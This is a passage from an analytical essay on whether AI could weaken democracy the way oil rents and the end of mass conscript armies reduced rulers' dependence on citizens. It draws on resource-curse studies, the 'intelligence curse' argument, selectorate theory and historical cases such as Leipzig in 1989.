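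Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their case on how countries changed over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil harmed democracy, Venezuela, for example, should have become less democratic as it came to rely more on oil. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As that reliance grew, democracy tended to decline in 8 countries and improve in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They also found no general harm from resources in their statistical models, and some results suggested a benefit.

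Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and raised two objections. One is that Haber and Menaldo's country histories lacked a control group. If the average democracy score of oil states rose from 20 to 30 while that of other countries rose from 30 to 60, anyone who looked only at the oil states would conclude that oil had done no harm. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when democracy spread across much of the world but more slowly in oil states.

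The other objection is that most of the two centuries of data contain little information about oil, because no country produced as much as 100 dollars' worth of it per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept much of the income. Governments then nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974.

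Andersen and Ross found a resource curse, even with fixed effects, when they allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so more than twice as often as countries with it. This is what one would expect if the effect depends on whether the government has the oil money, rather than on whether the country has oil. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change, because the records are too poor.

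The effect is also fairly small. With the break placed in 1980, an increase of about 2,600 dollars in annual oil income per person lowered a country's score by only 1 point out of 100 over five years. With the break placed in 1984, the score fell by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3 per cent of the variation over time in oil producers' scores after 1984. They think these figures are too low because they include democracies, where oil seems to have little effect.

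Missing data may be a simpler explanation for some of the disagreement. Authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics, and most researchers leave out any year for which a country's figures are incomplete, which removes many dictatorships from the sample. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, instead used the rest of the data to estimate several plausible values for each missing figure, then combined the results. When Lall repeated seven earlier studies this way, the more recent ones largely supported the idea of a resource curse, but only since the nationalisations of the 1970s. The central result of Ross's 2001 study did not hold up. That study measured oil by exports as a share of the economy, a measure Ross now considers flawed because poor countries use little of their own oil and so export more of it.

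Smith and Waldner are not convinced that the curse is general. Mexico and Indonesia were long-standing dictatorships with large oil industries, yet both became democratic around the end of the twentieth century. In their view, the evidence for a curse comes mostly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and suffers from survivorship bias. The data include only the small monarchies that survived to become independent states, and oil may have helped them survive. Without oil, Qatar might have become a province of a larger neighbour rather than a democracy. When they correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a curse.

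### What happens when the oil runs down

If oil money frees rulers from their citizens, losing it should make them dependent again. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They compared each country's democracy score before and after the peak with the general trend among the 36. Scores followed the trend for the ten years before the peak, then began to rise, and were about 9 percentage points above it after 15 years. Among countries that peaked after 1980, when governments were keeping most of the oil income, the rise was about 13 points. For earlier peaks it was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

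The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue started to fall about a year after the peak, and after ten years it was down by about 10 per cent of GDP in the countries with data. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Repression did not increase, and after a decade it fell sharply.

Other events around the time of the peaks might explain the gains, so Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries in which a war, a coup or another upheaval came close to the peak. The result held when they excluded those countries. But the countries with the largest gains include Hungary, where the collapse of communism is a more likely cause than declining oil and gas. Oil producers also remained much less democratic than other countries after their peaks. Those that peaked after 1980 had been losing ground to countries with no oil before their peaks, and their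 relative position then levelled off.

There is therefore reasonably good evidence that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive since the 1970s where they have controlled the income. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, which is the more relevant question for most of the countries now building advanced AI.

### How oil can make democracy less frightening

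Oil rents can also make democracy easier for the rich to accept. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that elites in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax away their wealth. If the government can use oil money to pay for what voters want, elites have less to fear. According to Ross's 2013 review, Dunning used this to explain why oil seemed to favour democracy in Latin America and hinder it elsewhere. Venezuela is the usual example. Terry Lynn Karl argued that oil was the single most important factor in creating the conditions for its democracy, which began in 1958 and lasted for decades.

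In an example with invented numbers, voters in a democracy would demand public services costing the elite 30, while keeping a dictatorship in power by force would cost it 15. The elite therefore prefers dictatorship. If oil brings the government 20, democracy would cost the elite only 10 in taxes, which is less than the cost of repression, so it would accept democracy. But if a dictatorship would let the elite keep 10 of the oil money, democracy would cost it 20 in taxes and lost oil money, and it would keep resisting democracy. Oil thus makes democracy less costly to the elite but also makes power more valuable to it, and Dunning expects the first effect to be stronger where inequality is high.

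The argument applies less easily to AI. Oil revenue reassures landowners because it doesn't come from their land. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, voters who wanted more from the government would have to tax the owners of those companies, who would be the elite. Rapid growth might still reassure these owners, because in an economy ten times as large as today's, a tax of 3 per cent of output would raise as much as a tax of 30 per cent does now.

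### Norway and Kuwait

Norway was a democracy long before it had oil. It became fully independent in 1905 and gave all adult women the vote in 1913, and its first large oil discovery came in 1969. By then it had honest officials, independent courts, a free press and a parliament that controlled the budget. When Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, fifteen years before it became independent from Britain, the ruling family had few rivals except the merchants.

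Norway and Kuwait both take most of the profit from their oil and save part of it. Norway's fund received its first deposit in 1996 and now holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars for each inhabitant. Kuwait started an investment fund in 1953, so saving doesn't explain how the two countries differ. The more important difference is that Norway went on taxing its people. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25 per cent tax on most of what they buy, and the government limits its spending from the fund to the fund's expected long-run return. That money covers roughly a quarter of the national budget, so a Norwegian government would still be in serious trouble if it lost the cooperation of its taxpayers.

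Norway is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that good institutions can replace a government's practical dependence on its citizens, because its institutions have kept that dependence in place, at least for now. The fund has also grown so large that future governments will need taxpayers less, and they will have to decide how much of its income to spend.

Kuwait is also a complicated case. It has had an elected parliament since 1963, with the power to question ministers and block laws, although the emir appoints the government. The emir suspended the parliament in 1976 and again in 1986. In August 1990 Iraq invaded, and the ruling family fled to Saudi Arabia. The family still did not need Kuwaitis' taxes, but for a few months it needed them to show the world that they wanted it back, and at a meeting that October it promised leading citizens that it would restore the constitution. Elections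 followed in 1992. In May 2024 a later emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider comparison. They found that windfalls from natural resources had political consequences in autocracies but no effect on the political system in democracies. Other studies suggest that resource income can make politicians somewhat harder to remove even in places that stay democratic. In American states, income from oil and coal has been associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, and windfalls in Brazil and Argentina have helped local politicians stay in office.

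### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could do to most countries what oil has done to some. Laine had argued in December 2024 that AI capable of replacing workers would weaken society's incentive to care about people. Drago had named the problem and drawn the comparison with oil in an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from the claim that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes has a financial reason to build schools, roads and courts, because these help people earn more. A software company that needs scarce programmers gives them high pay and free meals. Such spending would no longer bring a return with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all the work people do.

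Drago and Laine think AGI would be more like oil than like the steam engine. Producing it takes enormous investment, a few companies and states would probably control it, and they could earn money from it without employing many people. Governments would then rely on taxes from AI companies and their suppliers of chips, energy and land. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when other countries' revenues start to look like theirs. Based on Bastani and colleagues' estimates, a moderate wave of automation would not bring European countries close to that point.

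Some jobs might survive because people prefer humans to do them. Many parents, for example, would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the problem is who would pay for the school if neither the government nor employers gained anything from educated children and the parents had no wages.

They expect this curse to be worse than the one in oil states because AI would keep improving, would not run out, and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. They propose developing AI that helps people do valuable work instead of replacing them, spreading control of it widely, and strengthening democratic institutions before they are needed.

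Drago and Laine also give an older example in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, where they quote the sociologist Miguel Centeno. He argued in 1997 that American silver and generous bankers spared Spain's Habsburg kings the need to tighten fiscal control over their provinces. It is doubtful that silver also weakened the Cortes, the parliament of Castile. Silver seldom provided more than about a quarter of the crown's revenue. The Cortes attached conditions to a large new tax in the 1590s, when silver imports were near their peak, and the crown stopped summoning it in the 1660s, when much less silver was reaching the treasury.

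Peru's guano, bird droppings that it sold to Europe as fertiliser, is a better match because the state owned the deposits and needed few people to dig them. In the 1850s it abolished a head tax that fell mainly on indigenous people. They were better off without the tax, but the government now had less reason to deal with them. Centeno argues that guano let the Peruvian state survive with hardly any contact with the society it governed. The state later borrowed heavily against future guano sales, and it defaulted when the guano ran low in the 1870s.

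### How closely AI resembles oil

Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a government still needs people for its other work. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's oil exports, and the Shah fell within months. Although he had not needed most Iranians to pay tax, he had needed some of them to pump oil and others to defend him.

| What a government needs | What oil does | What AI might do |
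|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Replaces most taxes on citizens, if the state keeps the oil income | Replaces taxes on wages, but the state must collect from whoever owns the AI |
| Soldiers and police | Pays their wages | Does much of their work |
| Officials | Pays their wages | Does much of their work |
| Other workers | Pays for labour from abroad | Does most of their work |

The Gulf states have also gone furthest in replacing their citizens' work. Foreigners make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's. They build the houses, staff the hospitals and run the shops, and some Gulf states also recruit them into their security forces. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the government, which employs many of them mainly to share out the oil income. Migrants as a group are indispensable, yet they have almost no political influence, because an employer can replace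 any one of them and the state can deport those who organise. Citizens do much less of the necessary work but live far better, so their comfort does not come from the value of their work.

This shows that a state can look after people whose work it hardly needs, which is encouraging in one way. Drago and Laine are less hopeful, and the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea explains why. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly over 8,000 dollars per person a year and rulers who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Equatorial Guinea produced little oil until the 1990s, but the gap is very large.

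Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, attribute the difference to the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a communist-backed rebellion and had good reason to win people over. Equatorial Guinea's president faced no such threat and could keep the oil money within a small circle. If this is right, rulers can still treat people who pay no tax well, as long as neglecting them is dangerous. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that danger through surveillance and autonomous weapons, which oil alone could never do.

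Ownership is another difference. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil strengthened authoritarian rulers only after they took the income away from foreign companies. Private shareholders own most of the leading AI companies, much as they owned the oil companies before the 1970s. A government that nationalised AI companies or taxed them heavily would solve its revenue problem, but it would also gain the kind of income that has let other governments ignore their taxpayers. The experience of oil states suggests that it matters a great deal who controls the government, and how firmly voters control it, before the money arrives.

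AI might also produce less rent than oil does. An oil field earns rent because nobody else can pump from it, whereas a company with a good AI model has rivals who may soon have a better or cheaper one. Some readers of Drago and Laine objected that AI companies could never live off rent, because they would have to spend everything on keeping up. Competition would push prices down, and much of the gain would go to people who use AI. If many people owned profitable AI systems, the government would have to tax many people again, though as owners rather than workers. But competition between AI companies would do little for people who had no property and could no longer earn a wage. It could also shift the rent to the owners of the chips, land and energy that every AI company needs.

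One reader objected that Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which differ in too many ways for the comparison to reveal much about resources. This is a fair criticism of the example, but the statistical studies give the theory better support. Another reader thought that economic incentives work too slowly to matter, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine answered that all of these become easier once people have lost their economic role. Oil states offer some evidence for this reply, since their rulers have used the same oil income to avoid taxing people, buy support and pay for repression.

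A third objection is that the theory leaves out goodwill. Many politicians would not let people starve even if they had nothing to lose by it, and rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and most paid taxes for decades, so their treatment is a poor guide to how a state would treat people who had never been useful to it. The better reason for hope is that AI could make a decent standard of living very cheap. Even a government that cared only slightly about its people might then provide one without giving them any say in government, as several Gulf monarchies do.

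## Mass armies and the right to vote

A state with enough oil money can fund itself without taxing its citizens, but it still needs people to fight for it. Between about 1860 and 1945, the strongest states put millions of ordinary men into uniform, and many of these states extended the vote during or soon after a major war. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. If rulers shared power partly because they needed soldiers, an army of machines would remove one of their reasons for sharing it.

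In 1954, the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced a measure for this idea called the military participation ratio, which is the share of the population under arms. A country of 10 million people with 500,000 soldiers has a ratio of 5 per cent. He expected a higher ratio to make a society more equal, because rulers must win over the people who fight. In a passage quoted in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008), Andreski wrote that rulers have most to fear from ordinary people's quiet refusal to cooperate "when the state is fighting for survival".

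The United States had about 12 million people in its armed forces in 1945, or nearly 9 per cent of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4 per cent. These percentages do not show whether soldiers could have withheld their effort, or why a ruler would reward them with votes instead of money.

### The vote as a promise

An army can march a conscript to the front, but its officers can't watch everyone, and it is hard to make a frightened man fight well. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that does all the fighting. If the soldiers fight hard, the country wins. Otherwise it loses, and everyone gives up a fixed share of their income for good. The state catches some of the soldiers who shirk and excludes them from any future benefits. A soldier will therefore fight hard only if

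*b* × *p* × (*V* − *W*) ≥ *c*.

Here *c* is the burden on the soldier of fighting hard, and *p* is the chance that the state catches a shirker. *V* is the value of the soldier's future with the benefits, and *W* is its value without them. The factor *b* is less than 1 because people care less about later benefits than about present ones. If the elite offers nothing, *V* equals *W* and nobody fights hard.

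Soldiers get their reward after the danger has passed, so they have to believe that the elite will still pay it in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elite earns 100 a year and that soldiers will fight only for a benefit that costs the elite 10 every year. If the elite values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, paying for ever costs it 200 in today's terms. If the elite breaks its promise, the soldiers will not fight in the next war and the country will lose. The chance of a new war is 50 per cent in the year after a war ends and 2 per cent a year after that.

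| Income lost in a defeat | Expected loss from breaking the promise just after a war | Expected loss from breaking it in a long peace | What the elite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 115 | 52 | Nothing |
| 25% | 288 | 131 | The vote |
| 50% | 576 | 262 | Money |

If a defeat would cost a quarter of its income, the elite would pay 200 just after a war to avoid an expected loss of 288. After a long peace, the expected loss would be only 131, and the elite would stop paying. Soldiers can foresee this, so they would not believe a promise of money. A promise of the vote would be credible because the elite would grant it right after the war, while it still feared another, and voters could then set taxes themselves. If a defeat would cost half its income, the elite would keep paying even in a long peace, so it could buy the soldiers' effort without giving up power. Ticchi and Vindigni thus expect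 a moderate threat from abroad to lead to democracy, and a severe one to lead to welfare payments.

Unlike Andreski's ratio, the model explains why a ruler might give away power instead of money. But it makes two historically doubtful assumptions, that the elite can never take the vote back and that voters will tax the rich as heavily as the economy allows.

### Railways and missiles

States could not bargain with millions of soldiers until they could feed armies that large. Before railways, an army lived mostly off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; journal version 2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage measured how much this limit mattered. They collected the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and compared each country with itself over time, using 443 observations, each for one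 country in one year of war.

After 1859, when railways first played a major role in a war, armies were on average about 2 million larger and took an extra 2.1 per cent of the population. Armies did not grow in this way after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million and the share of the population serving in them fell by 2 percentage points. A state that can hit distant targets precisely has less use for a large army, and a large army is itself a target for such strikes.

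Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting a war tended to take over existing railways rather than lay more track, which suggests that governments did not build railways because they wanted large armies. However, their railway estimates change considerably when the two world wars are excluded. The evidence on missiles is weaker, since great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons fit the figures about as well. Still, technology seems to have made ordinary men militarily important for about a century and then much less important, long before anyone had autonomous weapons.

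### Who received the vote

Statistical evidence links conscription to extensions of the vote, but only in wartime. Between 1817 and 2000, a country that had not yet given all men the vote had about a 12 per cent chance of extending it in a given year if it was fighting a war with conscripts. The chance was about 2 per cent if it had conscripts at peace, and 1.5 per cent if it had no conscription, whether or not it was at war. These estimates allow for differences in income, urbanisation and other factors, but rest on only 47 extensions. Conscription had no detectable effect on other democratic reforms, such as making governments answer to parliament.

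Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden all extended the vote between 1915 and 1921, although they were neutral in the First World War. They had mobilised troops in case of attack, but their governments also feared revolution at home.

Prussia is the most important test of Ticchi and Vindigni's model, because it conscripted men for a century without letting them govern. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, Prussia abolished serfdom, and a law of 1814 required men to serve five years in the army and its reserve and fourteen in the militia. Germany added sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889. All men over 25 could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the chancellor answered to the emperor. In Prussia itself, a system that weighted votes by tax payments kept the rich in control. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that Prussia had no natural borders and would have lost so much in a defeat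 that its soldiers could trust it to keep paying benefits. Britain, protected by the sea, had to offer votes instead. The contrast fits the model, but France was about as exposed as Prussia and gave all men the vote in 1848.

In the Soviet Union, about 34 million people served during the Second World War, but they gained no political rights. They could vote only for candidates whom the Communist Party had approved. The government posted units behind the front to stop soldiers retreating, and the German invaders treated the population so brutally that people had their own reasons to fight. After the war, the Soviet government sent many returning prisoners of war to labour battalions or camps. In the terms of Clark and colleagues' game, the government badly needed its soldiers, but they could not leave.

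Colonial soldiers were in an even weaker position, because the empires that used them could usually recruit elsewhere. More than a million Indians served Britain in the First World War, but the reforms of 1919 gave the vote to only a few per cent of India's population. People from four towns in Senegal were an exception. They already elected a member of the French parliament, Blaise Diagne, who could bargain for them in Paris, and in 1916 France confirmed their citizenship in return for military service. Most other West African recruits remained subjects without a vote. In December 1944, French forces at Thiaroye, near Dakar, shot dead at least 35 West African soldiers who had returned from Europe and were demanding their back pay.

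Contrary to the assumption in the model, those in power can take back the vote when they no longer need the people who hold it. Black Americans won the vote after about 180,000 of them served in the Union army in the Civil War, and then lost it. The Union general William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. Once the federal government stopped enforcing the amendment, southern states excluded Black voters with taxes, literacy tests and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Hundreds of thousands of Black men served in the First World War without getting their votes back. In 1944 the Supreme Court outlawed primaries open only to white voters, but most Black southerners could not vote freely until after 1965.

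Women seldom fought, but the world wars made states depend on their work in factories, farms and hospitals. In 1918 President Wilson told the Senate that the United States could not have fought the war without women's services, and a constitutional amendment gave them the vote in 1920. Britain also enfranchised women in 1918, but only those over 30 who met a property qualification, which excluded many of the young women who had made its shells. French women did similar work but did not get the vote until 1944. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 and Finland in 1906, neither because of a large war. War work probably helped women's campaigns that were already strong, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for women to win the vote.

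### Taxing the rich

If soldiers wanted the vote so that they could tax the rich, taxes on the rich should have risen when poor men began to vote. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) examined top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013 and found no sign that extending the vote raised them. Mass mobilisation for war did raise them, by 15 or 17 percentage points depending on the statistical method. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7 per cent to 77 per cent during the First World War. In Britain, total taxes rose between 1913 and 1918 from about 5 to 10 per cent of a 100-pound income, and from 8 to 43 per cent of a 10,000-pound income.

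Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to a sense of fairness. If the state makes poor men risk their lives, people think it should make rich men pay. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions demanded the "conscription of wealth", and by July the government had proposed an income tax.

Governments also needed money, and a comparison of countries can't easily separate the two motives. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, therefore compared districts within one country, since they all shared the same national debt. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. In elections from 1918 to 1935, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote for each percentage-point increase in the share of a constituency's conscripts who had died. In 424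 parliamentary votes on taxes, MPs from the worst-hit constituencies were more likely to support taxing the rich, especially if they were Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money mattered as well.

*The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* adds that countries whose factories and other capital were badly damaged in the war raised these taxes much less, because they wanted to encourage rebuilding. But Scheve and Stasavage found that the response in France, which was heavily damaged, was as strong as in Britain and the United States.

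Elections seem to have determined whether wartime sacrifice was rewarded. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's two statistical models, mobilisation raised top tax rates by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by almost nothing in countries without them. In the second model, the gap was smaller and uncertain. By the 1920s and 1930s the British government no longer needed its wartime soldiers, but politicians still needed the votes of the survivors and of the families of the dead.

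### Soldiers from outside society

Some rulers avoided any bargain with their subjects by finding soldiers elsewhere. From the ninth century, many Muslim rulers relied on slave soldiers called mamluks. They usually bought them as boys from outside the Islamic world, then converted and trained them. Most kings in Western Europe could not afford to hire an outside army, so they depended on landowning nobles who fought for them but could also resist them.

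Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long Christian kings and Muslim sultans stayed on the throne. Their reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but the kings' reigns later became much longer. They link this to the limits that European nobles placed on their kings. A sultan with mamluks had less need to bargain with local notables. An earlier version of the paper, *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2011), suggests that this may be why the Glorious Revolution took place in England and not in Egypt.

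The two regions also differed in other ways. European kings increasingly passed the crown to their eldest sons, for instance, which alone may have made reigns longer and safer. Barons gained leverage over European kings, but peasants had little more say in France than in Egypt. The comparison therefore supports the idea that a substitute for local soldiers weakens whoever used to supply them, but it offers little evidence about ordinary people.

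Slave soldiers were also a dangerous substitute. In 1250 mamluks killed the sultan of Egypt, and their commanders then ruled the country for more than 250 years. The sultans had freed themselves from local notables but had become dependent on their own troops. Machines that obeyed orders would not seize power for themselves, but the people who controlled their software might use them to do so, and those people could be far fewer than the mamluks were.

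### Why democracies survived the end of the draft

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. France stopped conscripting in 2001 and Germany in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from anyone as a result. This is the best evidence that political rights can outlast the military need that helped create them.

But the governments still needed their citizens as taxpayers and workers, so we can't tell from these cases what would happen if governments stopped needing people in several ways at once. By the time the draft ended, nearly every adult could vote, and a party that proposed to restrict the vote would first have had to win an election. The United States ended its draft in response to public opinion, since the Vietnam War had made it very unpopular. Governments also kept the option of raising mass armies again. American men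 still have to register for a draft, and Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have brought back conscription since Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014.

Soldiers' other gains have lasted less well than the vote. The top rate of income tax in the United States was 91 per cent in the early 1960s and is now 37 per cent. Scheve and Stasavage argue that as mass wars receded, the left lost its most persuasive argument for taxing the rich, which was that they should make up for other people's sacrifices. They find little sign that globalisation caused the fall in top tax rates. If they are right, the end of mass armies reduced ordinary people's influence over policy but left their formal power intact.

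### Autonomous weapons and the people behind them

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that automating armies would remove one of the reasons rulers had for giving people the vote, and would also make autocrats harder to overthrow. He ranks military automation below the automation of work and rising inequality as a threat to democracy. That seems right for countries whose armies are already small, because their citizens have lost most of the leverage they had from mass service.

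Noahpinion's blog essay *The future of war is the future of society* points out that people with guns have long been cheap and easy to train, which is why guerrillas can defy powerful states. It predicts that autonomous drones could become cheaper than infantry at any scale. A government would then no longer need its citizens' willingness to fight abroad or their consent at home.

The war in Ukraine still required large numbers of soldiers in 2025, even though drones were causing most of the casualties at the front. Some drones could follow a chosen target and complete an attack after losing contact with their operators. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines from a distance. Ukraine had close to 900,000 people in its forces, and in 2024 it had lowered the minimum age for conscription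 from 27 to 25 because it needed more. Drones had changed what soldiers did, but people still had to hold ground, move supplies and look after the wounded.

An aircraft with no pilot on board still needs a crew on the ground. In 2011 the US Air Force said it needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who watched its video. An F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 for a mission. A Predator stays up much longer, so the comparison understates how many people the fighter needs for each hour of flight, but most of the work for both aircraft is support. AI can already do some of it, such as searching video and planning deliveries. Refuelling, loading weapons and repairing damage under fire will probably need people for longer.

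These jobs give leverage to fewer people than a mass army did. Suppose a country replaces 500,000 infantry with machines that need 20,000 technicians. It depends on the technicians as heavily as it did on the infantry, but it can pay them well, choose them for their loyalty and house them apart from everyone else. The other 480,000 have lost their leverage, even though the army still can't run without people.

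### Bringing back citizen service

Some politicians have proposed national service as a check on those in power. In 2003 Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman and Korean War veteran, introduced a bill to restore the American draft. He argued that leaders would be slower to start wars if their own children might have to fight. The House of Representatives rejected the bill in 2004 by 402 votes to 2. In a referendum in November 2025, about 84 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require every citizen, including women, to serve in the army, civil protection or other community work.

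Across many countries, conscription has not made coups against elected governments less common. Armies with conscripts overthrew such governments in Argentina, Greece, Turkey and Chile. George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff in the Second World War, had argued in 1945 that an army of citizens would not help anyone seize power. Conscripts do sometimes refuse to take part in coups, but professional officers usually run the army and can keep them from organising.

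Rangel's argument is better because it depends on voters rather than soldiers. Tchaouchev's findings suggest that people whose neighbours die in a war hold politicians to account for it. But the effect came from actual deaths. If machines did the dangerous work, conscripts would be safe, and their families would have little more reason than anyone else to object to a war.

Military service gives people leverage only if the army would be worse off without them. Germany, for example, still needs recruits. Since January 2026, German men have had to fill in a questionnaire about military service when they turn 18, but service is still voluntary, and the government is trying to attract volunteers by paying about 2,600 euros a month. If machines could do soldiers' work, a law could still make everyone serve, but the army would have no reason to offer them anything. The state would then mainly gain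 a year of each young person's time and practice in giving them orders.

A more useful scheme would train large numbers of citizens for work that an automated force needs, such as maintaining and arming its machines, and would rotate them so that no small group controlled that work. This would spread the remaining leverage more widely, but the workers would be less skilled and secrets would be harder to keep. The scheme would work as long as the machines needed that kind of help. After that, it would last only if the law kept the jobs for people and somebody could make the government obey the law.

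## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders

Even a dictator with a small army needs people to drive the vehicles, guard the prisoners and sign the warrants, and any of them might refuse. This check differs from mass service, where conscripts had leverage because a state at war needed millions of them to fight hard. The soldiers and police who face a crowd at home may number only a few thousand, and their leverage helps the crowd only if they choose to use it on the crowd's behalf.

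### How few supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of how many people a ruler has to please. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. Leaders can spend money on public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law, or on private rewards for the coalition, such as bribes and monopolies, and they keep whatever they don't spend.

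Suppose a ruler has a budget of 1 million, and spending all of it on public goods would be worth 500 to every inhabitant. If the ruler needs 10 supporters, each could be paid 100,000, so they will prefer private rewards. If the ruler needs 10,000 supporters, each would get only 100, so they will prefer the public goods. The preference switches at 2,000 supporters. People outside the coalition gain 500 each when it is large and nothing when it is small, even if the ruler cares equally little about them in both cases.

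A ruler with 10 supporters can also keep most of the million, because the supporters have reason to fear a change of leader. A rival could offer them 100,000 each for the first year, but would then choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate. A supporter who defects has an even chance of a place in that coalition if the selectorate has 20 members, but only a 1 in 100 chance if it has 1,000. Suppose that supporters value each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, and expect the rival eventually to pay as much as the present ruler. To keep them loyal, the ruler must pay each of them about 18,200 a year when the selectorate has 20 members, but only about 10,100 when it has 1,000. A dictator can therefore gain from a mass party in which every member is eligible for favours but few receive them.

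Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, examine how rulers respond to the threat of revolution. Free speech and freedom of assembly make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. Rulers who rely on oil or foreign aid lose much less money by suppressing these freedoms than rulers who rely on taxes. In their data, governments facing revolutionary pressure tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had such non-tax income, and to provide more public goods and become more democratic if they didn't.

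Critics found a flaw in how some of the theory's early statistical tests controlled for other influences. Its proponents accepted this but maintain that the size of the coalition still predicts how well governments provide public goods. The theory also explains the behaviour of generals better than that of corporals. Ten people can keep a dictator in office only if thousands of others obey them, and most of the others get little in return.

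AI could shrink both groups. Generals who commanded machines would not have to worry about corporals, and a ruler who controlled the machines directly might not need the generals. In the example, ordinary people would lose all of their public goods if the number of essential supporters fell from 10,000 to 1,000, but would lose nothing if it fell from 10 to 5, because they would already have none. By this reasoning, citizens of democracies have more to lose than people already living under a dictator.

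### What happened when forces hesitated

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready to stop them, though some militiamen had refused to turn out. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The officials in charge asked the leadership in Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and held their forces back. Apparently no one gave a final order to shoot, so there was none to disobey. But the leadership could not be sure what its forces would do against such a large crowd, and a month later it opened the Berlin Wall.

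In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, resisted from the Russian parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm the building, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, who were supposed to lead the assault, refused to go in. Several generals stalled or sided with Yeltsin, and the assault never took place. The coup collapsed on its third day, though some of these officers may have exaggerated their defiance afterwards.

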